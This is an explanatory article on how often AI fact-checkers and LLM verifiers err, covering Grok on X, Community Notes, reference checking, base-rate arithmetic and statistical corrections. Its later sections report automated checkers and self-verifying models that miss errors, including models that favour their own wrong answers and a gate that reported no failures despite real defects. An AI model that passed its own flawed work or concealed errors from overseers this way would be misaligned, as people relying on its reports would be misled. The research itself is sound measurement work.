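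The gap between bots and people looks less certain in a revised version of the study from September 2026. In that version, *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) covers 1,555,275 requests and uses 188 posts, each rated by three professional fact-checkers. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time, which reduced the gap from 9.5 points to 1.4. In both versions, professional fact-checkers gave the same post the same rating only about 60% of the time.

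The bots' answers also change what people believe. In a preregistered experiment with 1,592 US participants, Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that reading a chatbot's fact-check made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew the fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. People may also be persuaded by a chatbot's verdict when it is wrong.

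### Why disagreement with fact-checkers is not the same as error

Grok's 54.5% agreement with the fact-checkers doesn't mean it was wrong 45.5% of the time, because the fact-checkers disagreed with each other in 36% of comparisons and can't all have been right in those cases.

A rough model shows how much difference this makes. Assume that every post is true, false or mixed, and that each fact-checker picks the right label 79% of the time, with independent mistakes split evenly between the two wrong labels. Two fact-checkers would then agree on about 64% of posts, nearly always because both were right. Even a perfect bot would agree with a fact-checker only 79% of the time. A bot that agreed 54.5% of the time would be right about 65% of the time.

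The assumption of independence makes all the fact-checkers look more accurate than they are. They read many of the same sources and follow similar methods, so they will sometimes agree because they have made the same mistake.

Many disagreements may involve no factual mistake. Two people may rate different claims in the same post, or draw the line between "mixed" and "false" in different places. In the PolitiFact study by DeVerna and colleagues, a model that answered "half true" where PolitiFact had ruled "mostly true" got no credit, though the two ratings are adjacent on the scale. A bot that replies within a minute may also lack evidence that a fact-checker can find a week later.

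The bots' disagreements give a minimum for their average error rate that doesn't depend on fact-checkers. On posts that both bots rated, they gave the same rating 52.6% of the time. On 13.6% of these posts, one answered "true" and the other "false". Assuming each of those posts had a definite answer, at least one bot was wrong each time, so their error rates must average at least 6.8%. The actual average is almost certainly higher, because both bots can be wrong on the same post. This minimum is far below the 35% error rate that the rough model gives for Grok.

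### Which way the bots err

A comparison with Community Notes gives some idea of how often the bots accept false claims. Community Notes is X's crowdsourced correction system. Volunteers write notes about posts, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. When a note had flagged a post as misleading, Grok and Perplexity still rated the post as true 21% to 28% of the time.

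That may overstate the false acceptance rate, because a flagged post can mislead without being false. Wack and Warren examined displayed notes on posts that Grok had rated true. In 37.4% of cases, the note objected to the framing, missing context, outdated information or a side detail without disputing the main claim. If the same share held for the earlier posts, the bots' false acceptance rate would be perhaps a third lower than the raw figures.

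Wack and Warren collected a 10% sample of the posts from January and February 2026 in which users asked Grok to verify something, and analyzed requests about 29,294 posts. Of the posts on which Grok gave a definite verdict, it rated 51.4% "true".

As a check, a search-based model from Perplexity judged a sample of the same posts. It agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. If Perplexity were always right, Grok's false acceptance rate and false rejection rate would both be roughly 18%. But Perplexity also makes mistakes, and a falsehood that both models accept would not show up in this comparison. The estimate also leaves out the one-fifth of posts on which Grok gave a mixed answer. Of the 167 mixed cases that Perplexity could resolve, it rated 100 as accurate.

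Other tests use only false claims. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a January 2026 test of 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini and Grok, on ten false claims from the news. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. This is close to a false acceptance rate, though ten claims are a small sample and models released later in 2026 may do better. A test like this can't measure false rejection, so a chatbot that called everything false would get a perfect score.

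Test sets drawn from fact-checkers' rulings have a milder form of the same problem. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of the verdicts from 39 fact-checking organizations were "true", because fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look wrong. In a test set of 1,000 such claims, about 80 would be true, and the false rejection rate would be estimated from those 80. But on X, going by Grok's verdicts, about half the posts people ask about are accurate, so false rejections matter much more there than in the typical test set.

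### Fast verdicts and slow corrections

Grok's median reply time in Wack and Warren's data was 59 seconds. Only 3.3% of the posts it was asked about ever displayed a Community Note, and on those posts the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok. Nearly everyone who asked Grok therefore had no other verdict from X at the time, and usually never got one. Only 30.4% of Grok's replies named or linked to a source, so most gave readers little to check.

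Notes are even less help when Grok wrongly rejects a true post. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes saying that posts in the sample were accurate, but X displayed none of them because its software only displays notes marking a post as misleading. Raters had marked the notes supporting posts "Helpful" more often than the critical ones, 60.6% of the time compared with 50.0%.

The damage from any single reply may be limited. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (*Asking Grok*, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok and found that its answers often reach only small audiences.

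X now lets outside developers run programs that write Community Notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built one and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026 on posts that users had reported as potentially misleading. Grok 4 Fast searched for evidence, and GPT-5 mini decided whether each post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The program skipped 29.0% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead and another 6.9% because it had too little evidence. It published 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from X's volunteers.

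These notes all call a post misleading, so a note on an accurate post amounts to a false rejection. Raters who found fault with a note could give a reason. They chose "incorrect" in 24.0% of such ratings for the AI's notes and 22.6% for the human ones, a difference that could easily be chance. They chose "not needed" much more often for the AI's notes, 36.6% against 25.7%. Often the program had taken a joke, satire or an opinion literally. Every sentence in such a note can be correct, but the note still treats a post that made no factual claim as a false one.

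Overall, raters preferred the AI's notes. Politically moderate raters scored them about 10 points higher on a 100-point scale, and raters as a whole thought they had better sources and less biased language. But the raters judged helpfulness, and a well-written note with a reputable link can seem helpful to someone who hasn't checked it. The ratings also don't measure false acceptances, which would be among the 29.0% of posts that the program let pass.

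Community Notes will become less useful as a benchmark for AI as AI writes more of the notes, because a study that compares Grok with Community Notes is now partly comparing language models with each other. The newsletter Indicator found that automated writers' share of the notes rated helpful rose from 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in the first weeks of January. Some human volunteers also rely on AI, and 2.6% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's data cited Grok as a source.

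### Fake images and changing answers

Wartime posts are especially hard to verify because fake images spread before there is much reliable evidence. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) draws on about 130,000 posts and describes verifications by Grok that were inaccurate or contradicted each other. When Grok gives opposite verdicts on the same image, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody yet knows what happened.

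Grok's record was still mixed a year later. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East, Grok sometimes failed to recognize manipulated material and sometimes answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers such as Factnameh. ASL19's analysis covers only replies that mention Factnameh, so it may show Grok at its best, on subjects that a fact-checker had already investigated. Li and Bakker's program had little or no advantage over human writers on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker suggest adding tools such as reverse image search, which their program lacked.

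Over five months, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online and recorded 39 major errors, some of which the chatbots later corrected. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. This count is not an error rate, which would also require the total number of answers. Some of the errors came after Full Fact had published its own article on the claim, so a correct fact-check on the open web did not always prevent a false answer.

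For a separate project, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact put the same 22 ordinary questions, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, and none repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive subjects. But some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and a few gave different answers to the same question on different days. Asking each question only once would make such a chatbot look right or wrong depending on the day, so a reliable error rate requires asking the same question many times.

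## What a verdict is worth when most claims are true

An error rate measures how often a verifier misjudges claims already known to be true or false. To estimate how likely a verdict on a new claim is to be wrong, a user needs the base rate of false claims as well as the error rate.

The invented verifier from the first table accepts 25% of false claims and rejects 10% of true ones. Given 80 true claims and 20 false ones, it rejected 23, of which 8 were true, so a rejection had a 35% chance of being wrong. If the same verifier, with the same error rates, checks 1,000 claims of which only 20 are false, it still rejects 15 of the 20, but it also rejects 98 of the 980 true claims, so 87% of its rejections are wrong. Its acceptances look better than before, since only 0.6% of the accepted claims are false, but 98% of the claims were true to begin with.

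Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Write b for the base rate, A for the false acceptance rate and R for the false rejection rate. Then:

- chance that an accepted claim is false = bA / [bA + (1 − b)(1 − R)]
- chance that a rejected claim is true = (1 − b)R / [(1 − b)R + b(1 − A)]

Each numerator is the share of all claims that wrongly get that verdict, and each denominator is the share that get it, rightly or wrongly.

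A rejection multiplies the odds that a claim is false by (1 − A)/R, which is 7.5 for this verifier. At a 2% base rate, the odds start at 1 to 49 and rise to 7.5 to 49, a probability of about 13%. For a rejection to be right more often than wrong, the multiplier has to exceed 49, so even a verifier that caught every false claim would need a false rejection rate of about 2% or less.

### Checking references for fakes

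Scientific publishing is a good example, because nearly all references are real and editors badly want to find the ones that aren't. The AI-detection company GPTZero found invented references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at the large machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. Another conference, ICLR 2026, ran an automated reference checker and rejected papers with confirmed fakes. It reported that the checker had also flagged a significant number of real references.

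*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) uses a test of 2,526 references to find out which checkers are usable. Of the references, 1,036 are real, nearly all for papers from five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The rest are false in one of 14 ways. Some describe a paper that doesn't exist, while others describe a real paper but swap its authors, name the wrong conference, or change a word or two of the title. The researchers made most of the false references by altering real ones or having a language model invent them, and collected 108 real-world examples. In this test the "claim" is the reference itself, and flagging a reference means rejecting it.

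They tested 13 verifiers on 1,119 of the references. One was a program that checks whether a reference's DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, leads anywhere. The other 12 were language models working from memory. The share of real references wrongly flagged ranged from 4.3% for the DOI program to 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The table shows six of the 13, with the value of their verdicts if 2% of references are false. It also gives J, the discrimination index, which is 1 − A − R. J is zero when a verifier accepts false claims exactly as often as true ones, so that its verdict carries no information, and 1 when it makes no errors. (The two Claude models are from September 2026 and the other rows from May. The last column follows from the published rates by Bayes' rule.)

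| Verifier | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | J | Flags that are right | Passed references that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI program | 78.2% | 4.3% | 0.175 | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% | 5.0% | 0.426 | 16.3% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.4% | 15.4% | 0.752 | 10.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.4% | 16.1% | 0.755 | 10.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.3% | 41.1% | 0.426 | 4.0% | 0.6% |
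| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.9% | 70.2% | 0.209 | 2.6% | 0.6% |

Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks 10,000 references, of which 200 are false. It catches 183 of the false ones but also wrongly flags 1,578 real ones, so about one in ten of its flags is correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro catches only 95 of the 200 but wrongly flags 490 real ones, so about one in six of its flags is correct.

The order reverses for references that pass, where Sonnet is more reliable. Of the 8,239 references Sonnet passes, 17 are fake, so a pass cuts the chance of a fake from 2% to 0.2%. Gemini passes 9,415, of which 105 are fake, so its pass cuts the chance only to 1.1%. An editor who has to investigate every flag may prefer Gemini, while a reader who relies on the references that pass should prefer Sonnet.

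J isn't enough to make that choice. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 have the same J, 0.426, but a flag from Gemini is four times as likely to be right, while a claim that GPT-5.1 passes is about half as likely to be false. J measures how well a verifier separates true claims from false ones, but it matters just as much how the verifier's errors divide between flagging true claims and passing false ones.

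A paper with 50 references, all real, would get about eight wrong flags from Sonnet and two or three from Gemini. If Gemini's errors were independent, 92% of such papers would get at least one wrong flag from it. A conference that automatically rejected papers on a single flag would therefore reject nearly all of them. Kim and colleagues recommend treating a flag as a reason for a person to look, which seems like the least a conference should do.

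### How common are false references?

The 2% figure is an assumption and is probably too high for a conference. GPTZero counted fake references in 1.1% of papers, and an affected paper usually has many real references too. If each of those 53 papers had two fakes and every paper had about 50 references, the base rate would be about 0.04%, and only one Sonnet flag in 400 would be right. GPTZero will have missed some fakes, so the real base rate is higher, but nobody knows by how much. When Kim and colleagues measured the share of fake references in real submissions, they couldn't distinguish it from zero.

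The same verifier is far more useful where fakes are common. If a student asks a chatbot for a reading list and 30% of the entries are invented, 71% of Sonnet's flags will be right. The base rate doesn't affect how verifiers rank by the accuracy of their flags, because that ranking depends only on (1 − A)/R. A benchmark can therefore show which verifier's flags are more accurate without anyone knowing the base rate, but an editor needs the base rate to judge whether those flags are accurate enough.

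The ranking of verifiers depends on what counts as a false reference, and conferences haven't agreed on a definition. A real paper cited with the wrong conference is an error, but many people wouldn't call it a fake. If flags on such references count as false accusations, a different verifier comes first.

### What happens when the verifier can look things up

Letting a model look up references can help it catch more false ones, but can also lead it to reject more real ones. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 make up to five lookups per reference in several publication databases, it caught 96.7% of the false references, up from 83.7%, but wrongly flagged 47.8% of the real ones, up from 41.1%. The same happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could call a reference-checking program written by one of the researchers. Its false rejection rate rose more sharply, from 12.7% to 43.1%.

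The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, and real papers are often missing from at least one. To separate this habit from the models, the researchers wrote fixed rules and applied them to the same lookups in three databases:

| Rule | False references caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database lacks the title | 83.5% | 72.9% |
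| Flag if fewer than half have it | 41.7% | 20.1% |
| Flag only if all three lack it | 25.1% | 4.9% |

The strictest rule catches so few false references because many of them attach a real title to the wrong authors or venue, so the title search succeeds. A good checker has to compare the other details too, and detect when a search didn't happen. One database refused every authenticated request during the tests, and a program that treats a refused request as "no record found" will wrongly flag real references as false during an outage.

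Lookups don't always cause this many false flags. GPT-5.1 with the reference-checking program wrongly flagged 47.0% of the real references in the main test, but only 4.5% of those in a separate set of 341 references that ChatGPT had produced on 42 topics. The real references in that set were well-indexed journal articles, so the lookups seldom gave an ambiguous result.

The best results came from a two-stage design. The reference-checking program, bibtex-updater, first searches several databases, compares the title, authors, year and venue with the closest record, and returns "verified", a specific error, or "uncertain". Only the uncertain references go to a language model, which can do its own lookups. In the main test, the program sent 237 of the 1,119 references to Sonnet, which judged 151 false and two real and left 84 undecided. With the undecided ones counted as false, the two stages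 together caught 99.0% of the false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. If 2% of references were false, about one flag in three would be right. On a second set of references, they wrongly flagged 5.8% of the real ones, so about one flag in four would be right at the same 2% rate.

These figures are a best case. The researchers developed the program and the benchmark together, so the program checks for many of the errors the benchmark contains. They leave the program out of their ranking for that reason. The real references also came from DBLP, a computer-science bibliography that the program searches. A book chapter or a government report would be harder to confirm, and the two-stage design flags any reference that neither stage can confirm.

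### Error rates go out of date

A verifier's A and R can change, although all these calculations treat them as fixed. Kim and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 on the same references with the same instructions in May and September 2026. The model's name stayed the same, but its false rejection rate rose from 7.2% to 15.4%, and the share of false references it caught rose from 75.2% to 90.6%. At a 2% base rate, the chance that one of its flags was right fell from 18% to 11%. Changing the wording of the instructions moved false rejection rates by 10 to 37 percentage points.

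False rejections rose most on new papers. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of the real papers from 2021 to 2023, but 75.9% of those from 2024 and 2025, most of which appeared after its training data ended. Seven other models also flagged most of the recent papers, apparently treating anything unfamiliar as fake. Reminding GPT-5.1 that its knowledge had a cutoff eliminated its false rejections, but only because it then abstained on 94% of the recent references. It also abstained on 53% of the older ones, which it should have been able to judge.

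### From a pass rate to the true share

Developers who use a verifier to grade a chatbot usually care less about single verdicts than about the overall score. If 85% of the chatbot's claims pass, they may report that it is 85% accurate. That figure is correct only if the verifier wrongly accepted as many claims as it wrongly rejected.

Let T be the true share of correct claims and P the pass rate. True claims pass at a rate of 1 − R and false ones at a rate of A, so

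P = T(1 − R) + (1 − T)A = A + J × T.

Solving for T gives T = (P − A)/J. If S is the true-rejection rate, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, then A = 1 − S and the formula becomes

T = (P + S − 1)/J.

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for language models that grade other models' answers.

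Suppose a verifier passes 85% of all claims, including 95% of the true ones, and rejects 60% of the false ones. J is 0.95 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.55, and the share of claims that are true is (0.85 + 0.60 − 1)/0.55 = 0.818. Out of 1,000 claims, about 818 are true and 182 are false. The verifier passes 777 true claims and 73 false ones, so 8.6% of what it passes is false. It rejects 109 false claims and 41 true ones, so 27% of what it rejects is true.

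The pass rate was too high here, but it can also be too low. The two kinds of error cancel when T = A/(A + R), which is 0.89 for this verifier. The pass rate overstates a chatbot's accuracy below that point and understates it above. A chatbot that is right 60% of the time would have a pass rate of 73%, and one that is right 95% of the time would have a pass rate of 92%. The 35-point gap between them shrinks to 19 points because the verifier multiplies every difference in accuracy by J. A developer who improves a chatbot will therefore see only part of the improvement in its score.

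When falsehoods are rare, false rejections can greatly inflate the measured rate of falsehoods. The image-sharing site Pinterest uses language models to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that if the real share is 0.1%, a model that wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content will produce an estimate roughly twice as high. Missing a tenth of the violations would lower the estimate by only a tenth. The researchers suggest correcting the estimate once the rate of wrong flags reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

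A small correction to the overall rate doesn't mean that the individual verdicts are reliable. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) scanned add-ons for AI agents for security vulnerabilities. The scanner flagged 26.1% of the add-ons, and the corrected figure was 26.5%. But the scanner's error rates imply that about 16% of the flagged add-ons were not vulnerable. It missed about as many vulnerable ones, so the errors nearly cancelled out in the total.

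### How many human labels a correction needs

Developers estimate A and R from a calibration sample, a set of claims that people have labeled true or false and that the verifier has also judged. People sometimes label claims wrongly, as Seo and colleagues found in published test sets, and those mistakes carry over into the correction. Even with perfect labels, a small sample gives only a rough estimate of each error rate.

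Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that takes this into account. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected estimate is

[P(1 − P)/n + (1 − T)² × A(1 − A)/f + T² × R(1 − R)/t] / J²,

where n is the number of claims the verifier checked, and f and t are the numbers of false and true claims in the calibration sample. The first term reflects chance in the pass rate. The other two reflect uncertainty about A and R, and checking more claims does nothing to reduce them.

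If the verifier in the worked example checked 1,000 claims and people labeled another 200 chosen at random, about 164 of them true, the 95% interval for the share of true claims would run from 0.74 to 0.90. Treating the pass rate as that share would give a much narrower interval, 0.83 to 0.87, which doesn't contain the actual share.

The developer would get a more precise estimate here by ignoring the verifier and counting the true claims among the 200 that people labeled. That gives a margin of ±0.053, compared with ±0.083 from the correction. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats plain counting for the same number of human labels. If the verifier's two error rates are equal, both must be below about 15%, even in the most favorable case, where half of the claims are true. If 98% of the claims are true, both must be below about 2%. The researchers tested seven language models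 on people's preferences between chatbot answers and found none accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

The developer can use both the labels and the verifier through prediction-powered inference. This method starts with the pass rate and subtracts the amount by which the verifier overstates the share of true claims in the calibration sample, without dividing by J. In the example, the verifier passes 170 of the 200 labeled claims, and people find that 164 are true. The pass rate is therefore three percentage points too high, and the corrected estimate is 0.85 − 0.03 = 0.82.

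A refinement called PPI++ starts with the human count and uses the verifier to adjust it, giving the verifier less weight when its verdicts track the truth poorly. These are the 95% margins for the worked example, calculated from the published variance formulas:

| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±0.053 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±0.083 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±0.052 |
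| PPI++ | ±0.045 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction for any imperfect verifier with J above zero. They also compared the methods on real votes for one chatbot's answer over another's, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human labels for 10% of the votes. The judges' J was between 0.14 and 0.46. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with the Rogan-Gladen correction.

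This happens because the correction divides by J. At J = 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate moves the corrected figure by ten points. The correction can also produce impossible values. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviews of a paper were similar. The model wrongly labelled 3.2% of dissimilar pairs as similar, so any observed similarity rate below 3.2% gives a negative corrected rate, which the researchers set to zero.

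### When the calibration sample doesn't match

PPI++ looks better on those results, but the two methods rest on different assumptions. The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that A and R are the same in the calibration sample as in the claims being checked, though the base rate may differ. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the average error is the same, and this depends on the base rate as well as on A and R.

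Suppose the developer in the example had built a calibration sample that was half true and half false, as people often do to get enough false claims. The verifier would pass 67.5% of it, overstating the share of true claims by 17.5 points. Subtracting those points from the observed pass rate of 0.85 gives 0.675, which is far too low. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 0.818.

The correction fails badly when the error rates change. An editor might use GPT-5.1's error rates on references from 2021 to 2023 to correct its results for a list of papers from 2024 and 2025, all of them real. GPT-5.1 would pass only 24.1% of the list, and the correction would lower the estimated share of real papers to 18%. The editor would wrongly conclude that about four-fifths of the references were fake.

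*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting for a grader's errors can make a comparison less accurate. Mistral Large graded two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind because the grader was much worse at judging its answers (J of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's). Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points that wrongly ruled out a Gemma lead. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, and its interval excluded the true difference.

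Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before comparing them, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between them. That can mean drawing no conclusion, as *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did when the corrected difference between two conditions could have been anything from −15 to +20 points. The safest calibration sample is a recently labeled random sample of the claims the verifier is checking. Pinterest, for example, draws its validation samples with the same sampling scheme it uses for the measurement itself.

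### A checker that never found a fault

The extreme case is a checker with a J of zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate decided whether each test conversation had gone well. It reported no failures in one batch of 100 conversations, but people who read the transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. Typical problems with the system included items that the customer hadn't ordered and orders that wouldn't go through after the customer confirmed them.

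The Rogan-Gladen formula can't usefully correct a pass rate of 100%, because it gives a defect rate of zero or below whatever the error rates. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a zero count from such a gate puts no limit on the real rate of defects. This is true of their gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply, or broke one of a few fixed rules. It accepted conversations with ordinary defects, so it would have reported zero however common those defects were. A zero count from a checker of known quality can set a limit. If a checker catches 20% of faulty conversations and flags none in 100, then probably no more than about 15% are faulty.

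The language model that produced the quality scores wrote notes about suspected bugs for 125 of 220 conversations. However, it could score only intent, brand voice and personalization, so it put 113 of its 114 notes about confirmations and shopping carts under "brand voice". The gate never read those scores, so a larger model would not have changed the count.

The numbers come from one company's agent and from test conversations that deliberately included many awkward orders, so they won't carry over to other systems. To find out how common defects were, somebody had to read conversations without seeing the gate's verdict. Two people read the same 80. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and in seven of their eight disagreements one of them had missed a real defect.

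## Errors that the writer and the checker share

A verifier's false acceptance rate is an average over the false claims used to measure it. In practice, a verifier often checks the output of one language model, the writer, whose mistakes are not a random sample of false claims.

Suppose developers test a verifier on 1,000 false claims (the numbers are invented). Of these, 900 contain an altered date or name, and the verifier accepts 5% of them. The other 100 are popular misconceptions, and it accepts 80% of them. Its overall false acceptance rate is 12.5%. The same verifier is then used to check a writer that seldom gets a date wrong but often repeats misconceptions, which make up 70% of its errors. If the verifier accepts each kind of error at the same rates as before, it will accept 57.5% of this writer's errors.

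The checker is likely to miss the most errors when it is the same model as the writer or learned from much the same text. Whatever led the writer to produce a falsehood may also lead the checker to accept it.

### When a model checks its own answers

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, measured this with questions about medical images, such as where a finding is or how many findings there are. Six open vision-language models, which take both images and text, answered questions from five datasets. The researchers then showed each model the image, the question and its own answer in a fresh conversation, and asked whether the answer was correct.

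The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers, averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset. In 27 of the 30, the false acceptance rate was higher than the false rejection rate. The discrimination index J averaged only about 0.1, so an acceptance was very weak evidence that an answer was right.

A lenient verifier would accept many wrong answers, whoever wrote them. To separate leniency from a tendency to accept one's own errors, the researchers had every model judge the wrong answers of all six without knowing which model wrote them, producing 122,364 verdicts. They then adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how easily each writer's errors passed. Each model's odds of accepting its own errors were still 2.32 to 8.53 times as high as its odds of accepting other models' errors. A verifier that accepted half of other models' comparable errors would accept about 70% of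 its own at the lowest ratio and about 90% at the highest.

It is less clear why. Models might favor their own answers, whether right or wrong. In a smaller test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, they favored their own in both cases, and the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers. But Gemma 4 accounts for much of that average difference, and the pattern was reversed in two of the six models. One of them, MedGemma, had the highest odds ratio in the main test.

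Having a model solve a problem again without seeing its first answer, then comparing the two answers, missed most errors. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. Only 8.3% of the wrong answers were followed by a correct one. As a verifier, this method accepted between 83% and 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, which is worse than asking the model directly.

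Errors also survived when the system used the verdicts to revise its answers. After five rounds of checking and revising, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong but had been accepted, while between 1.5% and 5.9% were now correct. Some correct answers became wrong, and average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

Jin and colleagues propose a repair, MirageCheck, that replaces the general question "Is this correct?" with a test of one concrete distinction. For example, a model might answer that a shadow is in the left lung and then accept that answer when checking it. The same model first answers the original question again without access to its earlier answer. If the new answer is the right lung, MirageCheck turns the disagreement into a neutral question, "Which side is the shadow on?" A fresh call receives only the image and that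 question, and records an observation. A final call receives the observation and the two answers in random order, and selects the answer that the observation supports. The acceptance stands only if that is the original answer.

The second answer in this procedure only determines what to look for and doesn't count as a vote. A small experiment with 40 images suggests why that matters. The question was whether a marked region lay to the left or right of the middle, or above or below it. Without help, verifiers returned a correct verdict 48% of the time. Giving them the relevant coordinate raised this to 57%. With the other coordinate, which was just as accurate but irrelevant, they were correct 44% of the time.

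MirageCheck cut the false acceptance rate from about 71% to between 40% and 45% (the paper's tables give different figures) and roughly doubled J, to about 0.2. It also rejected more correct answers, and on one dataset the false rejection rate rose from 14.8% to 31.4%. In the five-round test, average accuracy ended at 41.3%, almost where it had started, so MirageCheck prevented the damage but corrected very little. It needed about nine model calls per question.

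The experiments tested small open models, mostly with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on a hard visual task. The rate of false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on ordinary images than on medical ones. The 71% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a large model with a search engine would accept a false sentence. The own-error effect may carry over better to such a model, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

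### Better writers make errors that are harder to catch

Even an unrelated checker has trouble catching a strong writer's errors. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 14 open models and GPT-4o as both writers and checkers on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers written by the small model Llama 3.1 8B, but 83% of those written by Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every writer had got wrong at least once, so the gap did not arise simply because the stronger writer failed on harder problems.

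The likely reason is that weak writers make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. A strong writer that overlooks a case early on tends to reason consistently from there, so its solution reads well but is wrong. When the writer was strong, a more capable checker, GPT-4o, improved the results little more than a model with 7 billion parameters did.

Problem difficulty also mattered, mainly for false rejections. Checkers often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were checking. In 39.1% of false rejections on hard problems, the checker's own answer contained a mistake.

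A false acceptance rate therefore goes out of date when developers upgrade the writer, even if the verifier stays the same. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, kept GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and tried writers of increasing size on grade-school mathematics. The false acceptance rate rose from 12% for a writer with 0.5 billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion, and then leveled off. If the small writer were wrong 45% of the time and the large one 10%, about 5.5% of all answers would be wrong and accepted in either case, so the upgrade would not reduce the number of errors that reach the reader.

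Rajput and colleagues studied a common way to save money, in which a cheap model answers every question and an expensive one takes over only when a verifier rejects the answer. On harder mathematics, with a 7-billion-parameter model writing the answers, GPT-4o-mini as the verifier accepted 42% of the wrong ones. GPT-4.1 accepted only about 5%, but it rejected 46% of all answers when 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the correct ones. Nearly half the questions therefore went to the expensive model, which largely defeats the purpose of saving money.

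The operators of such a system may not notice the errors its verifier misses, because they usually estimate quality from the verifier's verdicts. In one experiment, a second model replaced each answer the verifier rejected, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the writer on these replacements. The error rate estimated from the verdicts stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. This was a single training run, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

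*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested stronger models on harder material. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote proofs for recent olympiad problems, and mathematicians graded 1,860 steps. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest writer, and its errors were the easiest to catch. Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch, both for Gemini and for GPT-5, which did better on its own errors. Gemini's trouble with its own errors is therefore not clear evidence that models are worse at catching errors they wrote themselves.

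Weak verifiers in that test accepted nearly every step. Pandit and colleagues also found that all three models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they wrote correctly, which makes them somewhat optimistic. But that is a low bar, since a verifier that accepted every step would match the writer's score.

### Why repeated checks help less than expected

If one check misses too many errors, a developer may require an answer to pass several checks. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) works out mathematically how much this helps when the checks share errors.

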